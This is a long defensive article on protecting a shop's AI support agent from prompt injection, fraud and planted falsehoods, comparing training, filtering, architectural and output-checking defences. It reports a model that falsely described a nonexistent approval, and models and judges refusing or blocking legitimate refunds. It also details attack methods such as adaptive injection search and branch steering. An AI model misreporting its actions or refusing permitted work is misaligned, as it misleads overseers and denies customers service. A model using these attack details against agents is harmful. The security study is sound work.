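When it has a choice, the agent should take the step that the shop can undo. It can issue a return label immediately but hold the refund until the kettle arrives. When someone asks to change the email address on an account, the shop can wait 48 hours before making the change and send the old address a notice with a way to object. The delay prevents a thief from changing the address and resetting the password in one chat.

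Confirmations should go to a contact already on file, not one added during the same conversation or even the same week. This protects customers from impostors, but it doesn't protect the shop from dishonest customers.

Anything that fails these checks goes to a person, along with the reason it failed. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, notes that attackers deceive human support staff too. If an employee can override every limit, an attacker could bypass the code by deceiving that employee, so the employee's tools also need limits, even if they are higher.

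### One refund from message to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a £45 kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The table traces the request, and its last column covers the case where an attacker controls every word the model produces and every tool it calls.

| Step | What the model supplies | What ordinary code does | The most a hijacked model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Nothing | Reads the customer number from the login | Nothing |
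| Find the order | A request for recent orders | Returns only this customer's orders | Misdescribe them in the chat |
| Record the complaint | The item and a reason from a fixed list | Rejects anything not on the lists | Report a leak in a sound kettle |
| Decide what is owed | Nothing | Checks the delivery date, price paid and earlier refunds, and calculates £45 | Nothing |
| Apply the caps | Nothing | Adds £45 to both running totals, or sends the case to staff | Use up this customer's allowance |
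| Confirm | Nothing | Displays £45 and the card it will go to, and notifies the address on file | Urge the customer to agree |
| Take the kettle back | Nothing | Waits until the warehouse scans the parcel | Nothing |
| Pay | Nothing | Marks the item as refunded, then pays the original card | Nothing |
| Tell the customer | The conversation around the notice | Displays a notice with the amount and a reference number | Promise something else in the chat |

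What the attacker gains depends on who they are. A dishonest customer can get £45 back for a working kettle, but has to return it. An impostor who has stolen the customer's password can start a refund, but the money goes to the customer's card. A stranger who has planted an instruction in a delivery note might make the agent request a refund nobody wanted, but the customer can decline it.

The code marks the item as refunded before it pays because a customer might open two chats at once. If both chats checked for earlier refunds before either had paid, the shop could pay the £45 refund twice. When the item is marked first, a failed payment leaves the customer waiting for £45, which staff can put right.

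These limits also don't stop a customer from sending back an empty box, so the warehouse has to inspect returns whether a person or a chatbot approved them.

The risk in the last row of the table is harder to control. The model cannot pay £500, but it can write that the shop will, and an honest customer might rely on that. The shop can reduce the risk by having code write every offer and refund notice, and by stating beside the chat that every real offer or notice has a reference number. A court might still side with a customer who saw only a believable promise, so the shop also has to check the model's text.

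### What human approval adds

How much protection employee approval provides depends heavily on what the employee sees. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the employee has to judge a hijacked agent's request by the agent's own account of it. In the store-credit test, DeepSeek-V3.2's final message described an approval that had never existed, and an employee who read only that message would have had no reason to object.

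The screen should instead show, from the shop's records:

- the exact action the system will take, including the amount and destination;
- the order, its delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds;
- the rule that sent the case for approval;
- the customer's own words, and any other text the model read, exactly as it received them.

The last item matters because people and models can see different versions of the same email. The agent's summary can go at the bottom, with a label showing who wrote it.

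An approval should cover one action only. If an employee approves £45 to a particular card, the system should reject £46, or the same sum to another card. It should also store approvals where neither the customer nor the model can add or change them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) assume the agent may attempt anything, and they check each action from outside the agent. One of their example rules denies any protected action that has no approval on record, so a chat message claiming that a manager agreed would not be enough.

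Even a well-designed approval screen can fail if staff receive too many requests. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests, the checks in code blocked at least one action in 2.6% of honest conversations, while the second model did so in 24.7%. Some of those blocks were justified, for example because the agent hadn't yet asked the customer to confirm. Blocked actions went back to the agent in the tests, but a shop might be tempted to send them to staff instead.

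Suppose it does, and 10 of its 1,000 daily conversations are attacks. The table assumes that each checker catches all 10, which is optimistic, and that an employee spends three minutes on each case.

| Checker | Honest cases in the queue | Attacks in the queue | Share that are attacks | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26 | 10 | 28% | 1.8 hours |
| Second model | 245 | 10 | 4% | 12.8 hours |

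An employee working through the second queue could approve everything unread and be right 96% of the time. Ordinary work wouldn't correct the habit, because a wrongly approved refund looks the same as a proper one once paid. The ICML reviewers who submitted reviews containing phrases hidden in the papers show how easily people pass on text they haven't checked, though they were breaking a rule and may have been less careful than most. Support staff with a long queue also have less time per case than reviewers do.

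The shop can test its approvers by adding fake refund requests that they should reject and counting how many they approve. If they approve 6 of 20, approval is a weak safeguard, and the shop shouldn't rely on it as a reason to raise its caps. Shortening the queue would probably help more than reminding staff to pay attention. Code can approve or reject the clear cases, leaving staff with those that need judgement, such as a customer who says the courier photographed the wrong door.

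When an employee doesn't respond to an approval request, the request should wait or fail. If a system approves refunds automatically after an hour, attackers can submit requests at closing time, when no one is there to review them.

### What tight limits cost

Checks that only enforce the shop's existing policy seldom seem to prevent the right outcome. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests, 92% of the conversations in which code blocked an action still ended correctly, compared with 65% of those in which the second model blocked one. In one case the second model blocked a refund three times, although the approval was on record, because it required separate proof that somebody had completed the review. The customer ended up with a human agent.

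Checking also takes time. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, ordinary tasks took 44% longer with enforcement on one model that they ran on their own machines. Even with enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a fifth of the ordinary retail tasks. Current models should do better, but a shop still needs people for the cases its agent can't finish. Real customers may also give up and shop elsewhere, and success rates in these tests, which use simulated customers, don't measure that lost business.

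Caps and waiting periods cost more because they delay customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the £60 cap sends 100 refund requests a month to staff, at £4 each, and a £150 cap would send only 20. Raising the cap would save £320 a month. If five attackers a month get past the other checks, they could take up to £450 more in total under the higher cap, so the lower cap looks better. But if five of the 80 delayed customers stop shopping there, and each would have brought in £30 of profit, the lower cap costs £470 in staff time and lost profit to prevent at most £450 of fraud, so a shop that counts only fraud and staff time will set its limits too tight.

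Account recovery is the hardest case. Sending reset links only to addresses on file would have stopped the Instagram thefts, but many people need help because they have lost access to the address on file. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people whose accounts were stolen had no way to reach a human. NAAG, the national association of attorneys general, describes a letter in which 41 attorneys general told Meta that others have gone to public officials instead.

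A customer who has lost access to an old inbox needs a slower route that requires stronger evidence. The customer could prove control of the phone number on file, or of the payment card used for earlier orders, and then wait two days while the shop sends a notice to every contact address and number it has for them. The agent can explain this route and collect the documents, but an employee should make the decision. The shop should tell the customer at the start how long it will take.

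## Making the model ignore instructions in data

Limits enforced in code apply regardless of what the model does, but the kitchenware shop still wants a model that seldom follows injected instructions. A hijacked conversation wastes staff time even when no refund goes out, and a refund cap doesn't protect a review summary from manipulation. The shop has to choose a model and decide how much of the system may read untrusted text.

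### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence is to add a few words to the prompt. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, tests one version that puts markers around everything the agent reads from outside and adds a reminder not to follow instructions in it. Researchers call this marking spotlighting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes another version, sandwich prompting, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. An operator can add either to any model in minutes, but both depend on the model giving the reminder more weight than the injection.

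A firmer approach gives untrusted text its own role, such as "input", alongside the system and user roles. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes a filter that deletes any real role markers from that text.

The model cannot check whether text has been given the correct role. If the shop's software puts a forum comment in the system role by mistake, the comment gets the operator's authority. A model also has to be trained to use a new role before it can interpret that role as intended.

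### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (2024) treated resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn. Trainers show the model an input containing an injection, along with two possible answers, and train it to prefer the answer that does the real task. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, refined the method. They build each pair as follows:

1. Take an ordinary request and its data from a public collection, such as a request for a recipe with the data "Omelette".
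2. Pick a second request at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data.
3. Give the undefended model the original request without the insertion, and save its recipe as the preferred answer.
4. Give it the second request alone, and save its answer about yoga as the rejected one.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand, but its design affects both how useful the model is and how well it resists attacks. SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's real request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, a model trained this way completed only 15.5% of tasks. When Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the start, it completed 84.5%. Training on the model's own answers also helped. The attack success rate on another benchmark was 0.5% with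 those answers and 28.5% with answers from GPT-5.

Training then adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that is lower when the model behaves as the trainers want. Meta-SecAlign uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_undef(y_w | x_inj) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_undef(y_l | x_inj) ] )

- x_inj is the input with the injection in it.
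- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and θ stands for its adjustable weights.
- π_undef is the same probability for the undefended model, which stays fixed as a reference.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to the comparison between the two models.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

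The loss falls when the model in training becomes more likely than the reference model to give the recipe, or less likely to talk about yoga. Comparing the two models helps prevent training from damaging the model's other abilities.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter checks text for injections before the main model acts on it. It is usually a smaller model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks, and the application can drop or flag whatever it catches. Google uses such filters in Gemini, and also takes measures such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions.

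Other filters test how the text affects a model. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the data probably caused the call. Because MELON compares tool calls, it can't detect an injection that changes only the wording of an answer.

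An operator can add a filter without changing its model, and filters stop crude attacks. But an injection can look harmless. One that got past a commercial filter was worded like an office rule about logging changed appointments, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also flag many real office rules. Manipulation that contains no instruction is even harder to detect. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which existing defences, including content classifiers, detected none of the attacks that worked through the meaning of the text.

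### Attacks that adapt

Most of these defences did very well in their developers' tests because those tests used fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods they adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an injection, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest.

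| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwich prompting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table doesn't reliably show which is best. Two of the 12 defences, not shown here, mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce harmful content.

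The conditions favoured the attackers, who could make many attempts. In the automated attacks on filters, they could also see each filter's confidence score, which a stranger posting a review could not. But the people in the contest had only limited feedback, and collectively they beat every defence they faced. On a subset of cases tried by both people and the automated search, the people succeeded in every case and the search in 69%.

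A filter is worth having for the shop if it is cheap, because Nasr and colleagues found that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. But the shop shouldn't use the filter to justify giving an agent more power.

### A better reference for training

Chen's group followed up in October 2026 with *SecPO*, which identifies two faults in Meta-SecAlign: it trains on weak attacks, and its loss ties the model to an insecure reference model.

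Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for secure answers minus a penalty:

β · KL( π_θ(· | x_inj) ‖ π_undef(· | x_inj) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the penalty grows as the trained model's response to an injected input moves away from the undefended model's. Because the undefended model follows injected instructions, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards following them too.

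A better reference would be a model that ignores injections perfectly. No such model exists, but during training its answers are easy to work out. The trainers inserted the injection themselves, so they still have the clean input, x_clean, and can see how the undefended model responds to that. SecPO puts this response in the loss:

L_SecPO = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_undef(y_w | x_clean) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_undef(y_l | x_clean) ] )

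The only change is x_clean in place of x_inj for the undefended model. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that with an injection present, the undefended model is 60 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. Without the injection, it is 4,000 times as likely to give the preferred one. With β at 0.1, the value used for SecPO, the losses are:

| Odds of the preferred answer when the injection is present | DPO loss | SecPO loss |
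|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60, as before training | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| Even | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| 4,000 to 1, as on the clean input | 0.25 | 0.69 |

A loss of 0.69 means that the model's odds match those of its reference. Under DPO, the model starts at this loss, while it still follows the injection. Under SecPO, it reaches this loss only when it responds as if the injection were absent. Even then, SecPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer more than twice as hard as DPO does. The two losses push equally hard if the injection had no effect on the undefended model, so SecPO concentrates on inputs where the model was vulnerable.

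To deal with the weak attacks, Chen and colleagues search for a strong injection for each training example. An attacking model proposes eight versions, a judging model scores the resulting answers, and the cycle repeats 30 times. They then train the model on the best of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for a small Llama model, and they reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

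| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack, 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Text tasks, adaptive attack, 800 attempts per task | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| *Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed* | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| *Average of six tests of instruction following, science and maths* | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

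The first three rows give attack success rates, so lower is better. The adaptive attack is the one that broke Meta-SecAlign in 2025, and one of its designers confirmed that Chen's group had reproduced it correctly. Both improvements contributed. On the text tasks, stronger training attacks alone reduced the success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss reduced it to 13.3%.

The 8.8% comes from seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. Each success cost an average of $34.90 to find, which a scammer could easily recover from a false payment link. The shop can raise that cost by limiting attempts and watching for repeated ones.

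Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In another benchmark, the model also completed the user's task correctly in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so a user who checked only for the expected result would have noticed nothing wrong.

SecPO has held up better than the defences in the 2025 study, but it is new, so other researchers have had little time to attack it. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly with the model's reasoning mode switched off. SecPO also trains the model to leave injected text out of its output, which suits summaries, but the shop's translation tool needs to translate that text, which the training didn't target.

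### Figures for current models

Most businesses will use a large developer's model instead of training their own. These developers now train their models against automated attackers too. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again.

The most comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes that test AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports on Anthropic's system card, give these results for Gray Swan's tests:

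| Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

Each developer's newer model did much better than its predecessor. Comparing Opus 5 with Astra is less reliable, because the two companies may have used different sets of attacks. Attacks on Opus 5 also had a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on injection in their system card, so buyers should check the card for the exact model they are considering.

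Google's figures here are too old to help anyone decide whether to use Gemini 4. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attack attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model than Astra, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If those attempts had been independent,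 the success rate with 100 would have been 99%.

The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but succeeded 78.6% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A shop should therefore look for a test that resembles its own use. The Gray Swan attacks that OpenAI reports aim at harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments, so a low success rate is only weak evidence that a seller couldn't slant a review summary.

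Securing a model can also make it less useful. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks on a benchmark where agents must change their plans according to what they read, compared with 83.3% for the older GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals. The difference is only eight of the benchmark's 60 tasks, but a support agent that refuses harmless requests soon drives away the shop's customers.

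### One ticket through CaMeL and FIDES

Another approach is to prevent any model that reads untrusted text from taking actions, because it may follow instructions in that text. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between a planner model, which decides what to do but never reads untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes that text but has no tools. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, build on this idea and add labels that record where each piece of data came from.

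Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to read a support ticket, open a return if the ticket reports a leak, and send the returns team a one-sentence summary. The ticket does report a leaking kettle. It also contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, and another to mention in any summary that a manager has promised £200 in compensation. In a system built like CaMeL, the request goes through these steps:

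| Step | What the system does | What the ticket's author can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planner reads the employee's request and writes a short program | Nothing |
| Fetch | Ordinary code stores the ticket under a variable name and labels it as the customer's text | Nothing |
| Ask | The reader answers yes or no to whether the ticket reports a leak | The answer |
| Act | Code checks the labels and, if the answer is yes, opens a return for the order on record | Whether a return opens |
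| Summarise | The reader writes a sentence, and code sends it to the returns team | The wording, including the false promise |

The attempt to steal the customer list fails because the program has no step that emails the list and the reader can't add one, but the false promise still gets through.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to see it, and checks those labels whenever the program calls a tool. If the employee had asked the assistant to forward records to an address in the ticket, the plan would have been legitimate, but a rule could still have stopped the records from going to someone not allowed to read them.

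*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which the planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, rather than writing the whole program first. If a result is less trusted than what the planner has already read, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a reader model a question about it.

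FIDES also limits how much the reader can pass on. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so the operator can let it influence an important action while blocking free text. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on GPT-4o than a basic agent under enforced rules. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

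Even a small answer can be wrong. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for an attack that changes a decision within an approved plan, and notes that splitting planner from reader doesn't prevent it. The ticket's author might open a return that the facts don't justify, so the shop still needs its own eligibility check. The paper also notes that these designs struggle when the necessary steps are in untrusted data, as when a ticket asks staff to follow an attached repair procedure.

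Exceptions to the rules also need review. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that systems often relax their own guarantees to stay usable. If a system lets yes-or-no answers through, a plan that asks 20 such questions allows whoever wrote the ticket to choose among about a million combinations of answers, even though each answer seems harmless on its own.

Dividing the work among several agents can undo the protection altogether. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent passes text containing an injection to an email agent, whose planner treats the text as its own task and leaks private information. The shop's agents therefore need to pass on the labels with the text, and the receiving planner must not trust a message just because it came from another agent.

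### When the user is not honest

In that example an employee made the request and a stranger wrote the ticket, but in the shop's chat window the person making the request may be the attacker. Both papers from Chen's group assume an honest user and exclude direct injection, and FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes trusting the user as the field's standard assumption, but adds that it can be wrong.

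If a customer asks for a £500 refund that the shop doesn't owe, the planner would write a plan to pay it, and every label would show that the request came from the trusted user. SecPO's 8.8% is also irrelevant here, because SecPO trains the model to do what the user asks. The shop can't solve this by putting the customer's messages in the "input" role, since the model would then tend to ignore honest requests too.

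Some developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts in tests where a user tries to override the operator's instructions. This training should help against a customer who tells the assistant to forget the shop's rules. It may help much less against one who invents a plausible story and asks for an exception, as the simulated customers did in the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues.

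Labels could still establish who made a request. Costa and colleagues allow a label to list everyone who might have written a piece of data, and combining two pieces combines their lists. The shop could let the agent act on an order only if the list contains nobody except the shop and the customer who placed the order. A courier's note or a stranger's review could then never trigger a refund, but the customer's own words could request one. The shop's refund code would decide whether to pay.

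### The wording of a summary

The false promise of £200 reached the returns team without breaking a rule. CaMeL checks values when a program calls a tool. A rule for sending messages would normally check the recipient rather than the body, because a summary has to draw on the text it summarises. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which the recipient must be trusted but the message may draw on a web search. They also treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES doesn't check them by default.

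An operator could also make FIDES check replies, but a rule that blocked every reply based on untrusted text would block every review summary. The labels show that strangers' words influenced the summary, which the shop already knew, but not whether the summary is fair.

Designs that fix the plan in advance stop some of the cruder changes. Chang and colleagues observe that restricting an agent's actions can block off-topic requests, but it doesn't stop manipulation that changes only the content, since the agent still takes the approved actions.

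Training can partly protect against attacks that architecture does not stop. Chen and colleagues looked separately at 481 attacks closely related to the user's task, such as an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wanted a correct one. These succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. The attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the model would probably do better. Some of the attacks may have aimed at actions as well as wording.

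Restricting a model's summaries to set forms helps less than it seems to. In Pandey and Bhujang's security-log tests, the model could still choose a form that made an attack look harmless.

For reviews, the shop can go further by having the model process each review separately, so that one reviewer's text can't influence how the model reads another's. For each review, the model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the lid leaks and whether the kettle is noisy. Ordinary code counts the answers, and a template turns the counts into a sentence like "40 of 300 reviewers mention a leaking lid". An injection in one review can then change that count by at most one, whereas in a normal summary it might remove any mention of the leak.

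This works because the shop has many independent reviews and knows what to ask about. It does nothing about a seller who posts 100 fake reviews, and it misses any fault that isn't on the list. The shop could count how many reviews mention "another fault" and have an employee read those.

When the shop summarizes a single long email from a supplier, there are no other senders to outvote an instruction that keeps a price rise out of the summary. The shop can have the reader extract the price as a number and use code to compare it with the last invoice. For the rest of the email, it has to rely on a model that resists injection most of the time and on staff who open the original before they agree to anything.

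## Checking text before it goes out and correcting it afterwards

The false promise of £200 reached the returns team because nothing checked it against the shop's records first. Checking outgoing text can catch an error whether it came from an injection, a planted falsehood or an ordinary mistake. The table lists the checks from strictest to loosest.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
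|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, with values filled in by code | Any wording the shop hasn't approved | The wrong choice of template, or an error in the record | Stiff replies, and staff time to write the templates |
| Comparison with the record | A price, date or policy that differs from the database | Claims that the database doesn't cover | Software that can find the claims in a reply |
| Allowed list | Links, phone numbers and addresses the shop doesn't use | False text around a genuine link | Upkeep, and the loss of some useful links |
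| Matching claims to sources | Claims that no source supports | Planted falsehoods and omissions | More computing, and many refusals |
| Second model as judge | Slanted, odd or irrelevant replies | Anything that deceives the judge too | Another model call per reply, and false alarms |

All five need the complete reply, so the customer has to wait for it instead of watching the words appear.

### Templates, records and lists

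With fixed templates, the model picks a message and ordinary code fills in the values, as in the shop's refund notices. An attacker can't add text but may still influence which template the model picks. Across all of Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time without protection, and 11.8% when the log fields were marked as untrusted and answers were limited to set forms.

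Injected text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded more often when the model had to answer in a set form. The model labelled 33% of these attacks harmless, compared with 15% when the fields were marked but the answers were free. Limiting the answer does not stop the model from reading the false claim first. If the order record determines the answer, code should choose the template as well.

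For freer replies, software can pick out each price, date and policy and compare it with the database. It needs to check every value, because a reply can contain both the right one and a wrong one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an experiment that planted invented amendment notices in the documents behind an assistant for UK building rules. A typical answer gave the correct width for an escape stair, 800 mm, and then said that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring program found the correct value and marked many such answers as right. Comparing every value can still miss a change of meaning, because "you are not limited to 30 days" contains the right number.

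An allowed list should contain complete web addresses. If the shop allowed every page on its own website, the list would also allow forum profiles written by strangers. Phone numbers need to be converted to one format before the check, or a scammer's number with unusual spacing could pass.

### Source checks and judges

A source check usually uses a model to compare each claim with its cited passage and decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In tests by He, an attacker had planted false text aimed at 72 of the 150 questions. The table compares a source check with a simple filter that let the assistant retrieve text only from documents on an approved register.

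| Protection | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source check | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Approved documents only | 0% | 86% | 92% |

The source check reduced the attack success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, but mostly by refusing to answer. It let through 60 answers to targeted questions, of which 10 were correct. It never reported a contradiction, only that it couldn't confirm a claim.

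A more accurate checker would refuse less often, but it would still have trouble with planted falsehoods, because a false document supports the false claim drawn from it. The register worked better, although it doesn't test whether anything is true. It would also pass a falsehood in an approved document, so somebody has to control what goes on the register.

The check is more useful when it uses a different source from the answer. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents for security work, found that agents reliably rejected a false claim once they examined code that disproved it. If a poisoned document was the only evidence and the model knew little about the subject, the agent was very likely to accept the claim. The shop should therefore check a kettle's capacity against the manufacturer's data sheet, not the seller's page that the assistant just read.

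A source check also can't detect what a summary leaves out. To catch omissions, the shop can take the most common complaints from the individual reviews and check that the summary mentions each one.

A second model can judge qualities that rules can't, such as whether a summary is fair. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that injected text can change this model's verdict too. Some of the attacks contained no command and worked by altering the content or context of the text being judged, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. Committees of judges from one model family helped much less than committees that mixed families, because their members made the same mistakes.

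The judge is safer if it sees only the draft reply and the shop's records, not the email or review that led to the draft, although the draft may still repeat hostile text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies the same idea to the model that writes the answer, which receives only claims that other agents have extracted and checked against one another. This takes three or four sequential model calls per question.

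After months of running systems that used model judges to improve their own prompts, Wahi (2026) recommends in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a judge be treated as an adviser. The judge can't overrule a rejection by a mechanical check. In the shop, the judge could hold back a reply that passed the price check but could never release one that failed it.

The shop also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. In one of Wahi's early systems, a change to the prompt deleted the judge's scoring instructions, and the judge stopped producing readable scores. The software recorded 3 out of 5 each time without reporting an error. That was closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the broken prompt as an improvement. If the shop's judge returns an unreadable score, the software should hold the reply or send a standard one.

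### Answering from each source separately

When several passages bear on a question, the shop can stop any one of them from controlling the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a method called RobustRAG that works like this:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that it doesn't know.
2. A program counts how many of the answers contain each keyword. A passage that produces the same word fifty times still adds only one to the count.
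3. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

Each passage can affect only its own answer, as when the model reads reviews one at a time. This limits the effect of planted falsehoods as well as injected instructions, which few other defences do.

Suppose a customer asks how much a kettle holds. The shop retrieves five passages, and the model answers from each one separately. The shop accepts a figure only if it appears in at least three of those answers. The kettle holds 1.5 litres, but each hostile passage makes the model answer 2 litres.

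| Honest passages that give 1.5 litres | Honest passages without the answer | Hostile passages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 litres |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 litres |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 litres |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No answer |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | No answer |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 litres |

With one hostile passage, the rule gives the right answer whenever at least three of the four honest passages contain that answer. Even if the fourth also gives 2 litres by mistake, the false figure has only two votes against three.

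Three hostile passages are enough to defeat this rule, so it doesn't stop a seller who posts several fake reviews either. If only one passage contains the correct answer, the rule discards that answer along with the false one. This is normal for a returns policy, which may appear on a single official page among four irrelevant ones. Lowering the threshold to one would admit both the policy and the hostile passage. The shop should answer such questions from its records. As Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumbered the hostile ones.

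Tests of RobustRAG used ten passages, one of them hostile. On one set of short questions, a small Mistral model answered 71% correctly without an attack and 72% under the attacks tested. For 38% of the questions, the answer could be proved correct whatever the hostile passage contained. The proven figure is lower because it allows for every possible attack. With five of the ten passages hostile, no answers could be proved correct. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

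Reducing answers to keywords also loses detail, so the method suits facts better than prose. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also answers from each document separately, but then gives the model the full text of the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it picks the one with the higher-ranked search results. When a small Llama model wrote short biographies, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 56 for RobustRAG. With one hostile document in ten, it scored at least 71, and RobustRAG at most 53.

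Its guarantee holds only if no more than a fifth of the documents are hostile and the software rarely misjudges a contradiction. Passing on the full text also brings back some of the risk. A review might produce an ordinary answer when processed alone but also contain an instruction to leave out other people's complaints. Because that answer would not contradict the others, the review could reach the final model along with the honest ones.

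*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages instead of answers, which avoids a model call for each passage. More than half of the combinations must be free of hostile text for this to work. If the shop took its five passages in pairs, one hostile passage would leave six clean pairs out of ten, but two would leave three. Tan and colleagues designed the method to counter planted falsehoods, not injected instructions.

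Results for the same defence can vary widely with the test. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports that attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 6% of the time. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same Llama model and questions from the same collection, but mixed several kinds of attack. Attacks on RobustRAG then succeeded 15% of the time with one false document planted per question, and 58% of the time with five.

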